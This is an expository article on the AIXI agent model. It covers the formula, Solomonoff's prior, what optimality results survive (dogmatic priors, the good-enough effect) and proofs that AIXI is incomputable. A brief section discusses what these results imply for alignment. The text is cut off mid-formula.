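# Why AIXI cannot be computed, and which of its guarantees survive in approximations such as MC-AIXI-CTW

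## What is AIXI?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error how to collect reward in unfamiliar surroundings. Marcus Hutter defined it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) by combining two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, assigns a probability to every possible sequence of data, favouring those that short programs can produce. Sequential decision theory works out the best course of action for an agent that already has the probabilities. Hutter proposed AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible, while conceding that no program can compute it. Veness, Ng and colleagues built a working program from the idea in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2010). They treat AIXI itself as an "optimality notion", a standard for judging algorithms rather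 than an algorithm.

### The agent and its environment

The agent and the environment take turns. In each cycle $t$, the agent performs an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a function from histories to actions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and environment as two Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, another carries percepts back, and each machine has a work tape that the other cannot read.

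In this theory, an environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next percept, based on the past and the agent's actions. The only restriction is that a percept may not depend on actions the agent has yet to take, so it may depend on anything earlier, however remote. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that situations recur often enough for an agent to average over what happens in them. Hutter drops this assumption because, he argues, an agent whose percepts are the size of video frames will usually meet each one only once.

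The value of a policy is its expected total reward over the agent's horizon, which is the number of future steps whose rewards count. Hutter illustrates why the horizon matters with a series of chess games in which the only reward is one point for a win. An agent that maximized only the next step's reward would play terribly, because almost no single move brings a reward. The horizon has to be much longer than a typical game. Later papers often replace the fixed horizon with discounting, which counts all future rewards but gives more distant ones less weight.

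Suppose for the moment that the agent knows the true environment, $\mu$. Then the best achievable value after a history $h$ follows from a recursion:

$$V(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid h a)\,\bigl[\,r + V(h a e)\,\bigr]$$

with $V$ equal to zero once the horizon is used up. Here $r$ is the reward inside the percept $e$. For each action, average over the percepts that might follow, adding the reward now to the best value obtainable afterwards; then take the action with the highest average. This alternation of a maximum over actions with an average over percepts is the expectimax operation. An ordinary program can carry it out if the horizon is finite and $\mu$ is computable, though the cost rises steeply: with two actions and two percepts there are four branches per step, and so about a million paths at a horizon of ten.

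### Solomonoff's prior

The agent does not know $\mu$, of course. Solomonoff faced the same difficulty in a simpler setting, where a predictor watches a string of bits and has no influence on it. His solution starts from a universal Turing machine $U$, a machine that can run any program. Feed it random bits, one fair coin flip at a time, and let it treat them as a program. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the chance that the output begins with $x$:

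$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

A program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ bits has probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so each additional bit halves its contribution to the sum. A string of one million ones has a fairly high prior because a very short program prints it, while a typical random string of that length has a minute prior because no program much shorter than the string prints it. The shortest programs dominate the sum. The length of the shortest program for an object is its Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$.

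The predicted probability of the next bit is the prior probability of the string with that bit added, divided by the prior probability of the string so far. Programs whose output disagrees with the data no longer contribute, and shorter programs among those remaining get more weight. Solomonoff proved that these predictions converge to the true probabilities for data from any computable source.

Hutter's extension lets the programs read the agent's actions as input. Each program $q$ is then a possible environment that turns a sequence of actions into percepts. The probability of percepts $e_1 \dots e_k$ given actions $a_1 \dots a_k$ is the sum of $2^{-\ell(q)}$ over all programs that output those percepts when given those actions.

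Every such program is deterministic, which looks like a poor fit for a world with dice in it. But a random world corresponds to a great many programs, each with a different run of luck written into its code. Hutter showed that the sum over programs agrees, up to a constant factor, with a sum over probabilistic environments $\nu$:

$$\xi(e_{1:k} \mid a_{1:k}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:k} \mid a_{1:k})$$

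This $\xi$ is the universal mixture, and the set of environments in the sum is AIXI's model class. The class contains every environment that is lower semicomputable, which means that some program can produce ever-rising estimates of its probabilities that approach the true values from below, without ever revealing how far they still have to go. All computable environments are among them. (Agreement up to a constant factor is enough for the theorems about prediction. It does not guarantee that agents built on the two sums make the same choice when two actions are nearly equal in value.)

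### The formula

AIXI is what results from putting the universal mixture in place of $\mu$ in the expectimax operation. With $m$ for the last cycle whose reward counts, the action in cycle $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \bigl[r_t + \dots + r_m\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over programs that, given the actions, output exactly the listed percepts. The list begins at cycle 1, so it includes all past percepts, and a program that gets any of them wrong is excluded. AIXI learns only through this elimination and has no separate update step. Each remaining program $q$ has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so the sum measures how plausible one particular future is.

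The square bracket holds the total reward in that future. The sums over percepts average this total over all futures, and the maxima pick the best action at each step. The maximum over $a_{t+1}$ is to the right of the sum over $o_t r_t$, so the agent can choose its second action after seeing the first percept. The first action's score therefore includes the benefit of any useful information it brings in. The sums are not strictly averages, because their weights do not add up to one. Hutter leaves out the division that would correct this because it would divide every action's score by the same constant.

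The last sum is the learning part of AIXI, and everything to its left is the planning part. Veness and colleagues divide it there because the two parts are hard to compute for different reasons, and a designer can replace either without changing the other. The planner needs only a source of percept probabilities. Veness and colleagues prove that a weighted mixture of environments is itself an environment, so the same planner works with the universal mixture or with something much simpler. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar division between learning and acting. Assuming unlimited computation, he regards the learning problem as solved by Solomonoff, but the question of how to act optimally as still open.

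### A toy example

Suppose only two programs, A and B, are consistent with the history, and the agent can go left or right. The actual sum has infinitely many terms, but two are enough to show how it works.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of total weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4/5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/5 | 0.5 | 1 |

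With a horizon of one step, left scores 1/8 × 0.5 + 1/32 × 0.5 = 5/64 and right scores 1/8 × 0 + 1/32 × 1 = 2/64, so the agent goes left. Dividing both scores by the total weight, 5/32, gives expected rewards of 0.5 and 0.2 without changing the choice.

The agent learns nothing by going left, since A and B predict the same reward for that move. With a horizon of one, the agent will go left forever and never find out which program is right.

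Now let the horizon be five steps. Going left every time gives a total of 2.5. If the agent goes right first, then with probability 4/5 it receives 0, which eliminates B, and it goes left four times for a total of 2. With probability 1/5 it receives 1, which eliminates A, and it keeps going right for a total of 5. The expected total is 4/5 × 2 + 1/5 × 5 = 2.6, so the agent goes right. (At a horizon of four the two plans tie, so either is optimal.) The agent explores here because it has enough steps left to benefit from what it might learn, even though the formula has no term that rewards exploration.

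If A is the true environment, this agent earns 2, while a policy of always going left would have earned 2.5. This is consistent with AIXI's optimality. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments, weighted by the universal prior, but another agent may well do better in a given environment.

The example also shows how much AIXI's choice can depend on program length. Swapping the lengths of A and B would make going right worth 0.8 immediately. These lengths depend on the choice of $U$, and a different universal machine might have the shorter code for B. Hutter regarded this dependence as slight because any universal machine can simulate any other with an interpreter of fixed size, but when the programs being compared are only 3 and 5 bits long, the choice of $U$ decides the action.

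### Programs that fall silent

Some programs print a few percepts and then stop, or run forever without printing more. They contribute to the probability of the history so far but not to any of its continuations, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than the probability of that history. A probability assignment with this shortfall is called a semimeasure. The universal mixture has to include these programs because, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can tell which programs will keep producing output.

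The missing probability can be interpreted as the agent's chance of death, after which all rewards are zero. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but carries a one-half chance each time that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. If the reward in cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, always taking action 1 has value 1 and always taking action 2 has value 2/3, so the safe policy is better. If we subtract 3 from every reward, the actions give −2 and −1, and the values become −2 and −1/3. The dangerous policy is now better, because ending the interaction gives zero, which is more than the agent could get by continuing. In an environment that never ends, such a shift would not change which policy is better. This is one reason why *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), like Hutter's earlier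 work, requires rewards that are never negative.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They think it is at least as natural to interpret it as ignorance, in that some hypotheses stop making predictions and the agent has no basis for dividing their probability among the possible continuations. Solomonoff rescaled the probabilities at each step so that they add up to one, but the rescaled probabilities are no longer lower semicomputable.

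The one-line formula sums only over programs that output the complete list of percepts. It therefore leaves out any program that stops producing output before cycle $m$, along with any rewards from that program's earlier cycles. The recursion for $V$ does count those earlier rewards. The two versions agree for ordinary probabilities but can differ for semimeasures, and Leike argues that the recursive one is correct.

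### Is the true environment in the class?

The theory's main assumption about the world is realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the agent's model class. Eliminating and reweighting hypotheses can only find the true one if it had some weight to begin with. Leike and Hutter call this assumption rather weak for AIXI because its model class is so large, which seems fair for most purposes. If a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources, as most researchers believe, then the class contains every physical environment.

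The realizability assumption can fail because AIXI is not computable. An environment that contains another AIXI can lie outside the model class, and any environment that includes AIXI itself lies outside it. Genewein and colleagues count it among the theory's shortcomings that the agent cannot consider itself embedded in the world it acts on. An agent that runs on a real computer avoids this problem because it is computable, but its model class is much smaller, so realizability becomes a strong and often false assumption about the task at hand.

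## What has been proved about the ideal agent, and does any of it concern alignment?

Veness and colleagues, who introduced MC-AIXI-CTW, described AIXI as an agent that quickly learns an accurate model of its environment and then acts optimally. The learning claim has been proved only for the consequences of actions the agent actually takes. In some computable environments, AIXI does not go on to act optimally, whichever universal machine defines its prior.

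### What AIXI learns

Suppose the true environment $\mu$ is computable. In each cycle, take the probability that the universal mixture $\xi$ gives to each possible next percept, subtract the true probability, square the differences and add them up. Let $s_k$ be this squared error in cycle $k$, averaged over the histories that $\mu$ can produce. Then, for any sequence of actions,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} s_k \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2$$

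If the shortest program for the environment has 1,000 bits, the total error over the agent's lifetime is at most about 693. The error can therefore exceed 0.01 in at most about 69,300 of its infinitely many cycles, though we cannot tell from the theorem which ones.

The proof starts from the fact that the squared error in a cycle is at most the relative entropy, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of $\mu$'s probability for the percept to $\xi$'s. These logarithms add up over the cycles to the logarithm of the same ratio for the whole history, so the total squared error is at most the average of that logarithm. Since $\xi$ is a sum that includes $\mu$ with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the ratio never exceeds $2^{K(\mu)}$, so the total squared error is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

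This argument holds whatever the rewards are and however the agent chooses its actions. Veness and colleagues prove the result for any Bayesian mixture that gives the true environment some positive weight $w$, with a bound of $-\ln w$. If the model class doesn't contain the true environment, any model in the class still gives a bound, with an extra term for how far that model's probabilities diverge from the true ones.

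Leike notes that, for a deterministic sequence, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about 1.4 mistakes per bit of the program that generates the sequence. But its confidence in the correct next symbol approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function.

A planner must estimate future rewards as well as predict the next percept, and Leike proves a corresponding theorem for values. While the agent follows a policy $\pi$, the value that $\xi$ assigns to continuing with $\pi$ converges to its true value, with probability one. Hutter had proved a weaker form, in which the average error goes to zero. Leike's result holds because $\xi$'s probabilities for the entire remaining future converge to the true ones. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the value is a weighted average of them, two estimates of it cannot differ by more than the underlying probabilities do. AIXI's estimate of its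 own future rewards therefore becomes accurate eventually, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

### The option it never tries

An agent can predict its own reward exactly and still perform poorly. With a horizon of one step, the toy agent from the previous section always goes left. Suppose program B is the true environment, so that going right would give a reward of 1. The agent predicts 0.5 and receives 0.5 in every cycle, so its estimate of its own value is correct from the start, but it receives only half the reward it could get.

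The prediction bound holds for every sequence of actions, including one that always goes right. But for that sequence, it limits only the errors an agent would make about the results of going right while it was doing so. It does not guarantee that an agent that has gone left for a million cycles has correct beliefs about what would happen if it went right.

A longer horizon was enough to make the toy agent explore. AIXI's horizon can be very long and its prior includes every computable environment, so one might expect it to explore enough. Hutter thought so, and wrote in his 2005 book that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal.

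### Optimal by what standard?

No agent can act perfectly from the first cycle in an environment it does not know, so any standard of optimality for AIXI must be weaker than that. Hutter's early results used Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. He applied the same idea to pure prediction in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. There he notes that a predictor can easily beat the universal mixture in one chosen environment by giving that environment more weight, but probably at the expense of others.

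Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that every other policy is too, including the policy of repeating one action forever. Suppose another policy did at least as well as a policy $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. Then the two policies choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ there, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even when $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

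Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. Hutter's self-optimising theorem is more informative, but it needs the stronger assumption that the class of environments admits a self-optimising policy, meaning one whose long-run average reward reaches the optimum in every environment in the class. Under that assumption, an agent that maximises expected reward under a Bayesian mixture over the class is also self-optimising.

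Leike says that this theorem has caused "great confusion" because Hutter's statement of it left unclear which policy's history it refers to. Leike's version, which uses discounted values, guarantees that the Bayesian agent does well on its own history only if there are policies that could take over from it at a late stage, whatever it has done so far, and still get close to the optimal value. It is not enough for those policies to do well on histories they produced themselves.

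Ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states meet this condition if the horizon keeps growing. In these environments the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, and the agent eventually gets from any state to any other whatever policy it follows, so no mistake is permanent. The agent can discard everything it has learned and explore again from scratch, and the time this takes becomes a negligible fraction of the horizon as the horizon grows. Both the argument and the guarantee fail if the horizon is bounded.

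AIXI's model class does not meet the condition, because it contains traps. In one computable environment, going left in the first cycle leads to a reward of 1 forever and going right leads to 0 forever. In another, the rewards are reversed. Whatever an agent does first, it gets 0 forever in one of the two, so no policy is self-optimising in the whole class. The theorem does not apply to AIXI even if its actual environment is an ergodic Markov decision process, because the theorem covers an agent that considers only such processes. AIXI also has to allow for the possibility that an untried action leads to disaster.

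### The dogmatic prior

An agent that allows for traps can be deterred by imaginary ones. Leike and Hutter show that this can happen to AIXI with almost any policy one cares to name. Choose a computable policy $\pi$, say "always go left", and start from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 and goes on doing so forever. Since $\pi$ is computable, $\nu$ is lower semicomputable, so it was in AIXI's model class all along. The only change is to give it much more weight:

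$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This $\xi'$ still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so it is a universal mixture. Leike and Hutter call its prior dogmatic.

Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1. The weights are then 0.5 and 0.05, so the agent gives $\nu$ ten elevenths of its belief and $\xi$ one eleventh. Suppose that always going left has a value of 0.3 under $\xi$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

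| Hypothesis | Share of belief | Value of always going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu$ (punishes any departure) | 10/11 | 0.3 | 0 |
| $\xi$ (ordinary mixture) | 1/11 | 0.3 | at most 1 |
| Agent's overall estimate | | 0.3 | at most 0.09 |

The agent goes left, and would do so even if $\xi$ implied that going right brought the maximum reward forever. Its beliefs don't change while it goes left, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probabilities to everything it sees. After a million cycles, they are still split ten elevenths to one eleventh. In general, the agent is certain to stick to $\pi$ as long as $\xi$ gives $\pi$ a value above $\varepsilon$. Below that threshold, it may have little enough to lose that it deviates.

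The dogmatic agent still predicts very well. The mixture $\xi'$ gives each environment at least one twentieth of the weight it had under $\xi$, so the bound on total squared error rises by at most $\ln 20$, or about 3. For an environment of 1,000 bits, the bound goes from 693 to 696. The choice of universal machine therefore barely affects theorems about prediction, but no comparable result holds for action.

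Leike and Hutter apply the result to tasks that look easy. If an agent is rewarded with 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, but is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right, it will earn 1/3 per bit, where coin flipping would earn 1/2. An agent with a horizon of one step does succeed at this task, because it does not take eternal punishment into account. In a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines, a dogmatic agent can get stuck on any machine that pays something. Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for agents with a finite lifetime. Its universal machine scrambles the agent's actions before passing them on, so no action changes the expected reward and every policy is optimal.

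These priors are obviously contrived, but nobody has found a definition of a "natural" universal machine that rules them out. Markus Müller proposed weighting each machine by how easily other machines can simulate it, but the probabilities this requires do not exist. Another option is to require that the machine and some standard reference machine can simulate each other with short programs, but some dogmatic machines would pass this test. By Leike and Hutter's count, a dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ needs only about four extra bits to run the reference machine. The length of the program that the reference machine needs to simulate the dogmatic one depends mainly on the length of $\pi$, and a policy such as "always go left" is very short. This requirement also doesn't specify how to choose the reference machine.

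A more promising defence is that a prior encodes knowledge, and an agent that believes a departure will be catastrophic is right not to depart. An operator can also correct the agent's mistake by forcing it to go right once. If it then receives any positive reward, $\nu$ is refuted and no longer deters it. That seems correct, but it makes AIXI's success depend on a teacher who already knows which feared actions are harmless.

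The dogmatic prior also affects AIXI's title as the most intelligent agent possible. Shane Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy as its value in each environment, averaged over all environments with the weights of the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

AIXI has the highest possible score, but only because it maximises this same average. The result is guaranteed if the agent and the test use the same prior. If their priors differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum. For example, a test could put 99.9% of its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to 1 forever. AIXI would then score at most 0.001, while every policy with a different first action would score at least 0.999. With another choice of prior for the test, a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily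 close to the maximum.

Computable policies can score arbitrarily close to AIXI on the measure that AIXI maximizes. One such policy is a lookup table of AIXI's actions for the first $k$ cycles, with $k$ large enough that discounting makes later rewards negligible. The table is finite, so some program contains it, but this argument gives no way to find its entries.

### Good enough

Laurent Orseau proved that no universal prior, and therefore no choice of universal machine, makes AIXI asymptotically optimal. For each prior, there is a computable environment in which AIXI's value fails to converge to the optimum. Leike's version of the proof uses an environment with a home state and two actions. One action gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the agent at home. The other sends it down a corridor without rewards, which is longer the later the agent enters it, so a trip starting in cycle $t$ has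 a value of at most $1/t$.

Suppose the agent kept making such trips forever. Their true value shrinks towards zero, so by the convergence theorem the agent's own estimate of its prospects at those moments must shrink towards zero too. But the environment is deterministic and never contradicts the hypothesis that describes it correctly, so this hypothesis always keeps at least its prior weight $w$. Under that hypothesis the agent could stay at home and earn 1/2 per cycle, so it always values its best option at $w/2$ or more. This is a contradiction, so there must be a last trip.

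Suppose a second environment is identical up to that point and then changes so that an optimal policy would earn 1 per cycle. The agent never discovers the change and keeps collecting 1/2, so its value from then on is exactly 1/2 below the optimum. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

Asymptotic optimality is a strange goal in a world with traps, so AIXI's lack of it may not be much of a loss. An agent that has fallen into a trap satisfies it trivially, because none of its remaining actions is better than any other. To be asymptotically optimal in every environment, an agent would also have to try every trap in case it led to high reward. Leike credits Toby Ord with the resulting dilemma, that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. Other agents do achieve the property by exploring more, including one based on Thompson sampling, which acts for a while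 on a single hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs. AIXI's caution might well be preferable when mistakes are fatal. Still, Leike's conclusion about Hutter's expectation seems right: AIXI has no optimality result left that is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of prior.

### What bears on alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. Three properties of AIXI are relevant to it. First, AIXI's beliefs about the path it takes become accurate. Second, it takes the action that is best for the stated reward according to its own mixture. Third, its behaviour follows from a formula, so people can reason about it in advance.

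Accurate beliefs help an agent pursue bad aims as well as good ones. The agent may also acquire them too late. The theorem limits how often the agent's predictions can be badly wrong, but not how much harm a wrong prediction can do. The squared error in a single cycle is at most 2, so an agent whose total squared error is bounded by 693 can be completely wrong about an irreversible action, take it, and stay well within the bound.

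AIXI's only goal is the one in its formula, but no theorem about AIXI implies that the reward expresses what people want. The proofs require rewards to be numbers within fixed limits, but don't depend on where the numbers come from. Leike and Hutter mention AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that minimises reward, and observe that replacing each reward $r$ by $1-r$ turns a minimiser into a maximiser. If $r$ were a perfect measure of human welfare, an AIXI that received $1-r$ instead would work against human welfare as well as it could, and every theorem above would apply to it unchanged.

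Because AIXI's behaviour can be derived from a formula, Leike and Hutter can prove how it can go wrong without having to build it. But the derivation needs a particular prior. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for any deterministic policy there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one throughout the agent's life. A claim about what AIXI would do therefore needs either a specified universal machine or an argument that works for all of them, as Orseau's does.

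Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on the interpretation of semimeasures, accepts that AIXI does not solve alignment but argues that it "modularizes" the problem. The theory's reward can be replaced with a different utility function over histories, while the methods for learning and planning stay the same. Choosing a utility function that matches human values is then roughly equivalent to the alignment problem.

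This holds for prediction. The error bound does not depend on reward, so changing the utility function does not affect it for a given sequence of actions. But the utility function determines which actions the agent takes, and therefore what it learns. Even with a perfect utility function, the agent can fail because of its prior. If the prior is dogmatic about doing nothing, AIXI will do nothing for as long as it expects tolerable results from that, however much good it could do by acting. The prior is a separate module that also has to be right, and how to choose it is an unsolved problem.

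Values and beliefs are also not cleanly separate. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, shifting all the rewards was enough to make the agent prefer the deadly action to the safe one. Whoever writes the utility function has to decide how to score histories that break off, and that choice depends on what they take the missing probability in a semimeasure to mean.

A utility function over histories can refer only to actions and percepts, but people mostly care about the world that produces the percepts. A doctor wants the patient to recover, not just to look well on camera. AIXI's hypotheses about that world are arbitrary programs, with no labels to show which part of a program represents the patient.

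## Why can no program compute AIXI?

AIXI's formula contains a sum over every program that outputs a given list of percepts. To evaluate it exactly, a computer would have to determine whether each program ever outputs that list. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can settle questions like this for all programs. One such question, known as the halting problem, is whether a given program halts. Suppose a test could correctly predict this for any program. A programmer could then write a program that applies the test to its own code, then loops forever if the test predicts that it will halt and halts if the test predicts that it will loop. The test would be wrong about this program, so no such test exists. The proof that no program computes AIXI uses the same method, with an environment in place of the program that contradicts the test.

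### Approaching the universal mixture from below

The difficulty already arises for Solomonoff's prior $M$, which involves no actions. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how to approximate $M(x)$ by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total each time a program $p$ finishes printing the string $x$. (One computer can run them all by giving the first program a step, then the first two programs a step each, then the first three, and so on.) The total never goes down, and it converges to $M(x)$.

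Suppose that after a million steps, programs with a total weight of 0.30 have printed 1 as their first symbol, programs with a weight of 0.45 have printed 0, and programs with the remaining 0.25 have printed nothing. The probability of a 1 is then between 0.30 and 0.55. Running the programs longer would let us find it to any precision if every program eventually printed something, but some never do, and no algorithm can identify them all. So the lower bound keeps rising toward the true value, but the upper bound stays above it however long we wait.

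No program can compute $M$, however clever its method. If one could, a second program could use it to print a sequence of bits, always choosing a next bit to which $M$ gives a probability of at most 1/2. The first $t$ bits would then have a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But if the second program were 1,000 bits long, $M$ would have to give every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$, which is impossible once the stretch is 1,001 bits long.

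A predictor needs the probability of the next symbol given the string so far, which is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$. We can approximate both parts from below, but the ratio may go either way as they rise:

| What happens | Total for $x$ | Total for $x1$ | Estimated chance of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| A program of weight 0.10 finishes printing $x$ | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
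| The same program prints a 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The estimate still converges, because both totals converge and $M(x)$ is not zero. The conditional probability is therefore limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of answers that converges to the true value, but any answer in the sequence may be too high or too low.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017), the journal version of this work, includes a short proof by Tom Sterkenburg that no method can approximate these conditional probabilities from below. If one could, a program could search for a string after which $M$ gives a 1 a probability of at least 1/2, and then add a 0. It would always find such a string, because $M$ gives a high probability to another 1 after enough ones in a row. Repeating this forever would produce a computable sequence. On any such sequence,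 the probability $M$ gives the actual next bit must approach 1, but here it would be at most 1/2 infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

The same reasoning applies to AIXI's universal mixture $\xi$ once the actions are given. It also explains why the definition of the model class requires environments to have lower semicomputable probabilities for whole histories. If only the next-percept probabilities had to be lower semicomputable, the mixture over the class would not be lower semicomputable.

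### An environment that simulates the agent

Leike and Hutter prove that no program can compute AIXI, whichever universal machine defines the prior. This does not follow simply from the incomputability of AIXI's world model, because an agent only has to choose an action and might do so without knowing the exact probabilities.

Suppose a program computed AIXI's policy. Then another program could implement the following environment, $\mu$. In each cycle, $\mu$ runs the AIXI program on the history so far to find AIXI's next action. The reward is 0 until the first time the agent takes a different action, and 1 from then on.

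In $\mu$, AIXI always takes the action that the program computes, so it receives a reward of 0 in every cycle. AIXI's estimate of its own future reward converges to the true value, so it approaches 0. Since $\mu$ is computable, it is one of AIXI's hypotheses and has some prior weight $w > 0$. It predicts every percept with certainty, so AIXI's belief in it never falls below $w$. Under this hypothesis, any other action would bring a reward of 1 forever, so AIXI must value such an action at $w or more$. Eventually AIXI's estimate for its own policy drops below $w$, which makes the other action more valuable. This contradicts the definition of AIXI, which always takes the action with the highest value, so the program cannot exist.

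If AIXI is not computable, the contradiction disappears, because no program can implement $\mu$ and AIXI need not have it among its hypotheses.

No computable policy matches AIXI after every possible history. This is compatible with the dogmatic prior, because even an agent that is dogmatic about going left eventually tries something else if going left brings no reward.

Leike and Hutter's theorem also covers agents with a finite lifetime, but only when the lifetime is an input to the program. A lookup table like the one in the previous section is enough for any one lifetime, but no single program works for every lifetime.

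The argument is weaker against an agent that is only epsilon-optimal. Such an agent can keep following its own policy in $\mu$ if AIXI's belief in $\mu$ stays below epsilon. That belief may well be tiny, since the code for $\mu$ must include the code for the agent. The argument still rules out a computable agent whose shortfall from AIXI's value shrinks to zero over time after every history, because the shortfall would eventually be smaller than $w$.

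### Degrees of incomputability

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by how many times their definitions alternate between "there is" and "for all" before a condition that a program can check.

| Level | Example | What an ordinary program can do |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_1$ | Is this number prime? | Answer the question |
| $\Sigma_1$ | Does this program halt? (There is a step at which it halts.) | Confirm a yes |
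| $\Pi_1$ | Does this program run forever? (At all steps, it is still running.) | Confirm a no |
| $\Delta_2$ | Any question with a limit-computable answer | Guess, and change its answer finitely many times |
| $\Pi_2$ | Does this program halt on every input? (For all inputs, there is a step at which it halts.) | In general, not even settle on the right answer |

Higher levels add further alternations. Each $\Delta$ level contains the questions that a computer could answer with an oracle for the level below. For $\Delta_2$ the oracle solves the halting problem, and for $\Delta_3$ it decides whether a program halts on every input. A problem is "hard" for a level if a program with access to its solution could answer every question at that level.

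Leike and Hutter maintain that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable. An ordinary computer cannot even approach anything above $\Delta_2$, so they think a higher ideal would be useless as a guide to practical research. Their main results for AIXI are as follows, with an agent that already knows its computable environment for comparison:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Epsilon-optimal |
|---|---|---|
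| AIXI, finite lifetime | $\Delta_3$; $\Sigma_1$-hard | $\Delta_2$; $\Sigma_1$-hard |
| AIXI, discounting, recursive value | $\Delta_3$; $\Sigma_1$-hard | $\Delta_2$; $\Sigma_1$-hard |
| AIXI, discounting, iterative value | $\Delta_4$; $\Pi_2$-hard | $\Delta_3$; $\Pi_2$-hard |
| Agent that knows its environment | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ |

The $\Delta$ level in each cell is an upper bound on the difficulty, and the hardness result is a lower bound. Requiring exact optimality raises the upper bound by one level, and so does using the iterative definition of value with discounting.

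### The cost of exact ties

A program that keeps improving its estimates of two actions' values will eventually rank the actions correctly if the values differ. If the values are equal, the order of the estimates may keep changing. An agent can choose either action in a tie, but to follow a fixed rule such as "go left if the values are equal", it must determine that they are equal.

Leike and Hutter construct an environment that shows how difficult this can be. The agent first observes a number $n$, which stands for a program. The environment is a mixture of infinitely many components, one for each possible input $i$ to that program. If the agent goes right, it receives a reward of 1 forever in every component. If it goes left, it receives a reward of 1 forever in component $i$ if program $n$ halts on input $i$, and no reward otherwise.

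If the program halts on every input, left and right are equally good. If it fails to halt on even one input, left is worse by the weight of that component. An optimal agent that breaks ties by going left therefore goes left exactly when program $n$ halts on every input, which is a $\Pi_2$ question. But answering that question earns the agent no extra reward, since going right always earns the maximum, so an epsilon-optimal agent can go right without answering it.

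Even an agent that knows its computable environment may be unable to tell whether two actions have equal value. It can calculate both values to a million decimal places, but if they agree that far, they might still differ in the next place. The exact version of this agent is therefore not computable in general, although the epsilon-optimal version is.

### Counting only futures that never end

Hutter's 2005 book defined the value of a policy over an infinite horizon by taking the total reward up to cycle $m$ and letting $m$ grow. Leike and Hutter call this the iterative value. Write $\nu(e_{t:m})$ for the probability of the percepts from cycle $t$ to cycle $m$, given the history and the policy's actions, and $\gamma_k$ for the discount on the reward in cycle $k$. Leaving out a constant factor, the iterative value is

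$$W = \lim_{m\to\infty} \sum_{e_{t:m}} \nu(e_{t:m}) \sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma_k r_k$$

and the recursive value is

$$V = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \sum_{e_{t:k}} \nu(e_{t:k})\, \gamma_k r_k$$

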